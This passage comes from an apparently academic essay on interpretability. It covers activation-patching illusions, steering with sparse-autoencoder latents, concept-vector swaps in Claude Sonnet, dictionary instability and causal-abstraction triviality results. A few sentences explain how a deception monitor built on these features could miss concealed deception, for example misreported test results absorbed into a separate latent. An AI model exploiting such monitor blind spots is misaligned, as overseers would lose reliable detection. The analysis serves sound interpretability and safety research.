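The patch in the third row makes the network output 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores its input. But the patched direction combines h₁, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂, which can affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs. Moving along this direction transfers the variation in h₁ to h₂ and activates a pathway that is inactive on every normal input. Replacing both neurons completely, as in the fourth row, has no effect, which shows that the third row's result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also recommend removing the disconnected part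 of the direction and patching again. Here that leaves only h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

The same thing can happen in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports an example from GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, in which the model chooses between two names. Patching one direction in a layer of neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. The size of a patch does not reveal the illusion, because a patch along one direction never moves the activation vector further than replacing the whole vector would.

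Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. The comparison with whole-layer patching isn't decisive either. As *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. Still, if a pathway really is dormant, an explanation of what the network normally does can leave it out without loss, even though activating it reveals something about the network.

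### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested steering, the method behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. They could not examine Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They used existing sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had already labelled the latents from the texts that activate them.

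Their first results matched Anthropic's. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when they turned this latent up. When they turned it down, Llama stopped naming coffee as the Brazilian crop in a Swedish breakfast. Some latents for more abstract concepts also behaved as labelled, including one for regret and mourning that turned cheerful openings into sad stories.

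Other latents did not fit their labels. One described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to a photographer's exposure settings, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and asked Llama to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled "Morocco" affected words such as "morsel" and "morals".

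The manipulation worked in these cases. The coffin latent affected the output as its activations would suggest, so something in the network was probably responding to the letters "coff", but the label was wrong, as it was with phlogiston. A researcher who tested the latent only on sentences about breakfast would have taken the steering as confirmation that it represents coffee.

The effects also varied with the layer and the strength of the intervention. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. When the researchers turned up a tennis latent slightly, the favourite sport in Llama's answer changed from baseball to soccer. At twice that strength, the answer discussed tennis but then moved on to other sports. Five latents in layer 18 had labels related to coffee, and the researchers could not tell them apart by testing them on words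 chosen to fit each label.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their results don't show how often steering fails. The model and dictionaries they used were also much smaller than Anthropic's. But a company that relies on steering to keep a model safe needs it to work on nearly every input, and a few easily found failures are enough to show that a successful demonstration doesn't establish that steering is this reliable.

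### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic provide much stronger evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, their method finds a vector at each layer. The vector is the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases, on average over a thousand prompts, the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. Because of the averaging, the vector reflects what the model is generally ready to say, whether or not it is about to say it.

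Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but activations in the middle layers had a large component along the vector for "spider". The researchers then swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

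Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a randomly chosen alternative changed the answer to match in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model works out the animal before the number. It is also evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", so they were swapping the answers directly.

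Another control tested whether these directions have any special role. For 90 prompts, the researchers used a different method to find a direction for the intermediate step, from the average activations on other prompts that imply the same thing. They split this direction into a part that a few of the word vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of the prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the word vectors in later layers.

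This case is less open to the dormant-pathway objection than most. The activations already lay along the "spider" vector in the normal run, and the researchers had obtained the vectors beforehand from unrelated text, rather than by searching for a direction that would produce the answer 6.

The same method shows that a representation can meet Harding's conditions for one task and not for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and exchanged the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". "Spanish" was about equally readable from the activations in all the tasks they set, but the swap had very different effects:

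| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The model must use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but evidently not the information in this vector. Explaining how it names an author requires the vector or something equivalent, while explaining how it continues the passage doesn't. Harding's criterion is relative to tasks, which seems to be an advantage here, since a single verdict for the whole model would hide this difference.

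The model can also use information that the method does not detect. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the words the researchers could read from its activations. When they asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. A deception monitor built on these vectors could therefore flag a concept that does not affect the answer, or miss one that the model uses in another form.

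### One cause for many answers

The philosopher Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) offers a way to say what a feature would have to do to explain more than one answer. She argues that models can have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, and that this knowledge may be a causal-explanatory structure, a part of the system that both causes its behaviour and explains it. The idea goes back to Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the hundred sentences separately, and another has learned the twenty words. They understand the same sentences, but if both lost whatever lets them understand one sentence containing a certain name, the second speaker would probably also have trouble with the other nine sentences containing that name.

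For Davies, someone has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single state causes all the behaviour the rule covers. This condition is stricter than Dennett's for tacit representation. The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early would not count as tacit knowledge unless the early queen moves had a common cause inside the program. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can meet his conditions.

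Gurnee and colleagues ran something close to Evans's test. They wrote prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, then made the same swap of "France" for "China" in the model's internal representations each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. If it had stored these facts about France separately, we would have no reason to expect one change to alter all of them correctly. But across a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their vectors before the swap, especially number words. So there is good evidence of a common cause for some concepts, particularly countries, and little for others.

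### What a successful intervention adds

Joshi and colleagues call an explanation ontologically faithful if it correctly describes a system's real parts and processes, and instrumentally adequate if it serves a purpose such as prediction or control. A "deception feature" would be adequate for steering if turning it up and down reliably had the intended effects. To be faithful, it would also have to correspond to a real unit of the model's computation. Joshi and colleagues complain that much interpretability research claims faithfulness but demonstrates only adequacy. This criticism applies to most steering demonstrations, and some of the latents that Ronge and colleagues examined were not even adequate.

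An intervention gives better evidence when researchers use it to choose between explanations. Suppose Sonnet either memorised the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, or identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. Both explanations predict the answer 8, but only the second, which includes an intermediate variable for the animal, predicts that exchanging "spider" for "ant" will change the answer to 6. Without that variable, we would have to treat the new answer as a coincidence, so the variable passes the indispensability test on this prompt. In their experiment on the Kobe Bryant prompt, Templeton and colleagues only set latents to zero, which was less able to rule out rival explanations. Exchanging California for another state would be a better test.

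The variable may be indispensable even if no particular direction is. Swapping individual word vectors changed the answer on 60% of the 90 prompts, and swapping directions that combined several of them changed it on 61%, so we could use either in an explanation. This is only a weak test of how much the choice matters, because the combined directions came from the same set of vectors.

The swap also doesn't settle claim (c), about what the variable represents. The researchers defined the "spider" vector by its tendency to make the model say the word. Later layers use the vector to find the number of legs, which suggests that it does more than prepare the model to say "spider". But a state that represented only the word could have the same effect if the model had learned which number goes with that word. Asking the model more questions about the animal would narrow the possibilities.

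Finally, a successful swap doesn't show that the model has only one variable for the animal. Sonnet might have separate variables for the animal's name, its body and its habits. In ordinary text these would nearly always change together, and swapping "spider" for "ant" could change them all at once.

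## Is there one correct set of features?

If Sonnet has several variables for an animal, two dictionaries could divide them up differently and still predict the same answers. This is a general problem for the indispensability test. Suppose every good explanation of a network's behaviour uses a dictionary, but several dictionaries work equally well. Then a good explanation needs a dictionary but no particular latent, because for any given latent, an equally good explanation leaves it out.

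### Tree, sidewalk and sidewalktree

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". A similar choice arises with activations. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that mentioning a tree adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and that mentioning a sidewalk adds (0, 1). We can describe the vectors with either of two dictionaries, whose directions all have length 1:

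| Text mentions | Vector | Dictionary A: tree, sidewalk | Dictionary B: tree, sidewalk, sidewalktree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree | (1, 0) | tree 1 | tree 1 |
| A sidewalk | (0, 1) | sidewalk 1 | sidewalk 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | tree 1, sidewalk 1 | sidewalktree 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly. A has fewer entries, but B uses only one active latent per text. Standard SAE training penalises total activation, which is also lower with B (1.41 instead of 2 for the third text). An SAE with room for a third entry would therefore tend to learn "sidewalktree" even if the network treated trees and sidewalks as separate variables.

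The later layers might give us a reason to choose between A and B. If one later neuron depends only on the first number and another only on the second, A describes what each neuron receives, while B needs an extra rule that a sidewalktree counts as both a tree and a sidewalk. If some later neuron responds only when both are present, explaining that neuron requires the combination too. But SAE training uses only the activation vectors, which are the same in both cases.

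### Two runs, two dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A simple way to test uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice with different seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting weights.

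Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same activations in the same order, and only the seed differed. The researchers then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They did this twice, once with the vectors that detect latents and once with the vectors that rebuild the activations. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That corresponds to an angle of at most about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

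Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the latent would be active. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. So a latent with a clear label may not appear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

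A larger experiment gives a more favourable picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. They compared only the directions that rebuild the activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of a dictionary's latents were what they call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. When they ran GPT-2 on reconstructions with randomly chosen latents left out, omitting stable latents harmed its predictions far more than omitting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

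These results make the disagreement between runs less alarming, at least for GPT-2. But they measure average effects, and a rarely active latent could still be important on the few texts where it is active. Unfinished training doesn't seem to explain the instability, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% as the researchers extended training to ten billion tokens.

The type of SAE also matters. The main experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. In SAEs that penalise total activation, 0.3% of latents were unstable and 81% were stable. But with a similar number of active latents, these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. A researcher could make a dictionary look more reproducible just by choosing a method that reconstructs the activations less well.

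### Missing parts and compound latents

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which means inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a new latent lowers the reconstruction error, it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, they exchanged the overlapping latents instead of adding the new one.

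They did this with a series of GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 12,288 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the first. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and no direction in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it much above 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error was 2.52 and 2.23, so the increase was about half as large. New latents appeared at every step up to the largest dictionary. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but this doesn't tell us whether a much larger one would be complete.

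To test whether latents were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary itself. This "meta-SAE" learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 more basic directions, using about four at a time. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It broke a latent for rugby into parts for sport, Ireland and words beginning with R. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

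This is good evidence that many latents are made up of recognisable parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein latent may not consist of these parts. The meta-SAE also relies on the same sort of assumptions as any other SAE, since its training favours describing any input as a sum of a few things.

A posit doesn't have to be atomic to be indispensable. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but we still need water to explain why rivers freeze. Similarly, GPT-2 might use a direction for Einstein as one variable when it recalls facts about him, even if that direction is a sum of others. To find out, we would have to intervene on the whole direction and on its parts and compare the effects. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

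### Why general latents disappear

Larger dictionaries often replace a general latent with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. In one of Anthropic's early experiments, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had separate latents for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encoded readable text. In a related effect called absorption, the general latent remains but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may be inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word.

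*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective would produce these effects even if the network had a general variable. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for any word beginning with L and a further (0, 1) for "lion", so that "lion" has the vector (1, 1). A dictionary that used a separate latent for each of these directions would have a total activation of 2. If the lion latent points along (1, 1) instead, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of 1.41, and the L latent can stay at zero. The arithmetic is the same as for the sidewalktree. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary of this kind, no latent is active only when some other latent is also active. Latents that exactly tracked a general concept and a specific one would violate this condition, since every occurrence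 of "lion" is an occurrence of a word beginning with L.

The same analysis suggests that a dictionary has no natural size. As we add latents, the optimal dictionary keeps dividing the data until every direction found among the activation vectors has its own latent. That dictionary would only list the data, without the compression that Dennett requires of a real pattern.

Absorption would also be a problem for a company monitoring its model for deception. If the dictionary has a separate latent for misreporting test results, the general deception latent might be inactive in those cases. An alarm based on the general latent would then miss them, even if the network represented all kinds of deception with a single variable.

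### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week as a cycle. If the seven days were equally spaced around a circle in a plane, one dictionary could have a latent for each day, with only one active at a time. Another could have four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, with at most two active at a time. Both would reconstruct the seven vectors exactly, but only the first would have a latent for Tuesday, and neither would have a latent for the circle.

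In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) develop a general theory of such cases. They argue that many concepts form low-dimensional manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves or curved surfaces). An SAE can represent a manifold globally, with a small group of latents whose combinations include the whole shape, or locally, with many latents that each respond to one region. They say this is why the shape is rarely visible in individual latents, and they recommend looking for groups of latents that belong together.

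On their account, two dictionaries that share almost no latents may both capture the same concept. Paulo and Belrose's comparison matches latents one by one, so it would count this as disagreement.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg nevertheless think that there may be one correct set of features, which they call atoms. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, f(x) = Az(x), with one column of A for each atom. They assume that there are M atoms in all, that no text uses more than K of them, and that none has a negative activation. They also assume that, for some positive number γ,

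‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This ensures that two different lists of K atoms can't produce the same activation vector. If they did, the difference between the lists would have at most 2K non-zero entries, and A would turn it into zero.

From these assumptions, they prove that the atoms are unique in the following sense. No dictionary that meets the same conditions can describe all the activation vectors exactly with fewer than K latents per text. If a dictionary describes them exactly with fewer than M entries, some texts will need at least 2K latents. If it does so with M entries and K latents per text, it consists of the same atoms, perhaps in a different order.

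The proof also requires every set of K atoms to occur together in some texts, with strengths that vary enough not to fall into a limited number of lower-dimensional patterns. This is demanding, because with only 1,000 atoms, ten to a text, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. The condition covers all possible texts, not just those in a training corpus, but some sets are impossible even in principle, such as one that includes jazz but not music, since any text about jazz is also about music.

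Peng and colleagues therefore treat general and specific features separately. Suppose that jazz is present only when music is. Then we can subtract some multiple λ of the music direction from the jazz direction, and compensate by increasing music's activation by λ times that of jazz. The sum is unchanged, and each latent is still active on the same texts. So even if the theory is correct, it determines when nested features are active but not their directions, and someone who wants to steer a model towards jazz can't use it to work out which vector to add.

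The theorem also excludes dictionary B, which contains the sidewalktree, only by assumption. Its conditions forbid two descriptions of the same vector, and B can describe (1, 1) as either a sidewalktree or a tree plus a sidewalk. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to expect that a trained SAE will avoid B.

Real SAEs have too few entries to include all the atoms, but according to a further result, the "recovery principle", a dictionary trained with the right number of active latents will recover the most common atoms first and keep them as it grows. More precisely, a dictionary of m entries approximately recovers an atom if the atom's frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked below m. This guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only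 with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

They tested the principle on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and checked three predictions:

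- **Persistence.** Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries.
- **Shared latents across data.** SAEs trained on different texts should agree about features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. As a comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually almost none.
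- **The return of general latents.** A general latent that splits should come back once the dictionary is large enough. A latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the test words beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 latents, and 95% in the largest.

The third result and Dorrell's concern different training objectives, so they need not conflict. Dorrell analyses a penalty on total activation. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but don't penalise their strength, so a general latent and a specific one can both be active with no added penalty if the limit is high enough. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. They conclude that much of the splitting in earlier work may have come from limits that were too strict. If so, that splitting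 was an artefact of the method, and a better method can remove it.

The persistence result concerns only a small part of the largest dictionary. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of 131,072. The result doesn't show how many of the other 98% would reappear if someone trained the same dictionary with a new seed. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries get larger. Both findings could be true if SAEs reliably recover common features but use their remaining latents differently in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents are less often active fits this explanation.

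None of the three tests includes an intervention. They compare dictionaries with one another and with labelled texts, which shows that certain directions are a stable way of describing the vectors, but not that a model computes with them. Such evidence is also hard to find in embedding models, because the embedding is the final output and no later layer uses it. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the theory on the residual streams of language models, where researchers could add interventions of the kind Gurnee and colleagues used on Sonnet.

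### What identifiability requires

Other researchers study what would make an SAE's solution unique, without assuming that there are true atoms to find. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs with unlimited data would give almost the same directions and activations, apart from the latents' order and signs. They prefer this definition because researchers can check whether two runs agree, but have no independent list of true features to compare them with.

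Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still disagree about which features are active on an input. For example, both could have learned dictionary B, but one could describe the vector (1, 1) as a sidewalktree while the other described it as a tree and a sidewalk. Nelson and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for some dictionaries. For any way an SAE with such a dictionary assigns activations to its latents, there is another assignment that rebuilds the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

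Nelson and colleagues identify four conditions that together make the answer nearly unique. The reconstruction error must be small, and the data must cover the space of activations densely. The latents must occur in varied combinations, so that no two are always active together. Finally, latents that are active together must have sufficiently distinct directions. This last condition resembles the inequality in the atomic theory, but it applies only to combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can measure it on a trained SAE. Nelson and colleagues also changed the SAE, for instance by allowing negative activations so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their versions were more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction errors.

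An identifiable method can still find the wrong features if its assumptions are false. PCA gives a unique answer for almost any set of data because it requires its directions to be at right angles and ranks them by variance, but this is no reason to think that a network computes with principal components. Agreement between SAEs may also partly reflect a shared starting seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helps to explain why another group found closely matching latents in neighbouring layers of the Gemma models.

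### What is left to commit to

One response is to avoid claiming that any latents are real. If we could always replace a dictionary with another that worked as well, the choice between their latents would be a convention, like the choice between metres and feet. Researchers would then judge dictionaries by what they can do with them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, show how this could work on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They computed directions for the name that completes the sentence, the repeated name and the order of the names, then tested whether they could edit the same information with SAE latents, even if those had different directions. Some SAEs trained on sentences of this kind worked about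 as well as the computed directions.

They also found that another choice of attributes led to approximately the same reconstructions after something like a change of variables. This could happen because different attributes can describe the same sentence. If we know that Mary is the recipient, John is the giver and the recipient comes first, we can work out that the first name is Mary, the second is John and the second is repeated, and vice versa.

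But this response is too strong as a general conclusion, because it assumes that every latent has an equally good alternative. In the GPT-2 experiment, about half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and nobody has produced equally good dictionaries for that layer without them. Until someone does, we have more reason to regard those latents as real than we have for an arbitrary unit of measurement.

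A second response is to commit only to what all good dictionaries share. This follows from the indispensability test, since a posit that appears in every good explanation is indispensable to all of them. It also seems feasible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs and built a new dictionary of the original size from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary dictionary. But some of its latents became less reproducible in the process, which suggests that a good reconstruction also needs directions that vary between runs.

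It is hard to decide which dictionaries are good. If we count dictionaries of every size as good, many latents will fail the test because small dictionaries have no room for them. If we count only one type of SAE, the dictionaries may agree because they share an assumption. For example, a hundred SAEs that penalise total activation could all contain the sidewalktree. Agreement is much better evidence when the methods make different assumptions and each dictionary also predicts the effects of interventions. The studies of seeds and sizes mostly don't meet this standard.

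The third response is to commit to a subspace, such as a plane, without committing to particular axes. This seems right for the days of the week. The dictionaries with seven and four latents share at most one direction, but both require the plane. The response also seems right for the sine and cosine directions in the network that adds on a circle.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs has this source. The unstable latents of one run mostly lay in the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. To show how this can happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this shows a possible cause of instability and doesn't prove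 that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

A subspace is worth committing to only if it is small. By one measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 were spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions. Saying that the network uses something in a region that large is hardly more informative than claim (a), that the directions exist. The claim that the network uses a plane for the days of the week is much more specific and could turn out to be wrong.

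Even in a small subspace, the axes may matter. The directions for trees and sidewalks also span a plane, but if one later neuron depends only on trees and another only on sidewalks, rotating the axes makes the explanation worse. We could test this by moving the activation vector in different directions within the plane and observing which later computations change. If some directions have separate effects and their mixtures do not, we have reason to commit to those directions as axes. If every set of axes describes the effects equally well, we need only the plane to explain them.

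## Would the same methods find structure where there is none?

Intervening on a plane's directions gives us reason to believe in particular axes only if the result could have counted against them. Harman's physicist has evidence for a proton because he probably would not have seen the trail without one. Similarly, an explanation that includes a California variable supports belief in that variable only if the method behind it would not have found one in a network that had none. Joshi and colleagues warn that structure can score well on interpretability metrics even when it is no different from what random baselines contain. They note that the same problem arises elsewhere when people test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data, and cite a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity that disappeared once they corrected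 for the number of tests.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is the most exact account so far of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires the two to respond alike to matching interventions. Take an algorithm for (a AND b) OR c, where each input is 0 or 1. It first computes m = a AND b and then outputs m OR c. Now take a network with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

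h₂ = ReLU(c)

y = h₁ + h₂

We read the output as 1 if y is above zero and as 0 otherwise. The network is right on all eight inputs, but so is a lookup table. To find out whether it computes m on the way, we can do the following:

1. Choose a translation between the two, here that h₁ stands for m and h₂ for c.
2. Run both on a base input, such as (1, 0, 0). Both output 0.
3. Run both on a source input, such as (1, 1, 0), and record that m = 1 and h₁ = 1.
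4. Run both on the base input again, but with m and h₁ held at the recorded values. The algorithm outputs 1 OR 0, which is 1. The network gives y = 1 + 0, which we also read as 1.

Step 4 is an interchange intervention because it sets an internal variable to the value it would have had on another input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, and here it is 100% because they agree on all 64 pairs.

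A rival algorithm computes u = a OR c and w = b OR c, then outputs u AND w. It gives the same answers on all eight inputs but fails the test. On the base input (0, 1, 0), u is 0 and w is 1. On the source input (1, 0, 0), u is 1. Under the rival algorithm, copying u from source to base would therefore change the output from 0 to 1. But both inputs put the network in the same hidden state, h₁ = h₂ = 0, so copying any part of that state from one run to the other can't change the output.

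Real networks seldom keep a variable in one neuron. If the hidden neurons were p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, m would be (p + q)/2, not either neuron alone. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts the activation vector into new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards. They usually train the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, and usually allow only linear maps.

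### If the translation may be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped the restriction to linear maps. They prove that a perfect alignment map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
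- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem does not apply to the small network above because its hidden layer loses information. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h₃ = a + 2b, that has no effect on the output. The hidden state now identifies the input, so we can make the rival algorithm pass. We translate each hidden state into its values of u and w, plus a third coordinate that records the input. Copying u = 1 into the run on (0, 1, 0) gives the coordinates u = 1, w = 1 and "the input was (0, 1, 0)". No normal run produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it translates back into, and we choose one for which the network outputs 1. There are 24 such combinations, three for each input, and infinitely many hidden states to assign them to. Assigning them all in this way gives 100% accuracy, because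 the translation then contains a list of the rival algorithm's answers.

The general proof relies on the same freedom, and Sutter and colleagues describe its map as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly loses no information about its input, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption, that the model can produce every output, can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

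The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so they also trained maps. Their main language task was to complete a sentence with the indirect object's name. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this variable to pick the name. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem did not predict this result.

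Linear maps were better at distinguishing trained from untrained models. The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect at every stage. This looks like a good reason to trust linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues find it appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned some of the task too.

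The flexible maps had limits as well. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. For an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy on a random network. But for an algorithm that copies the first object and then answers in a single step, they stayed at about 50% even on the trained network. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm.

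### Labelling the states of a rock

Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised this problem in the philosophy of mind. They argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then computation is almost everywhere. A rock passes through slightly different states as it warms in the sun. If a program goes through the states A, B and A, we can label the rock's first three states A, B and A, and by this standard the rock has run the program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must have separate parts for the program's separate variables, and that these parts must affect one another as the variables do. The labels on the rock describe only what happened, and not, for instance, what the rock would have done if the program had started in state B.

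Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because it survives Chalmers's reply. An alignment map assigns each variable its own coordinates, and a perfect map gives the right result for every interchange intervention. Requiring the right causes and counterfactuals is therefore not enough to exclude the trivial cases, and the map itself must also be restricted.

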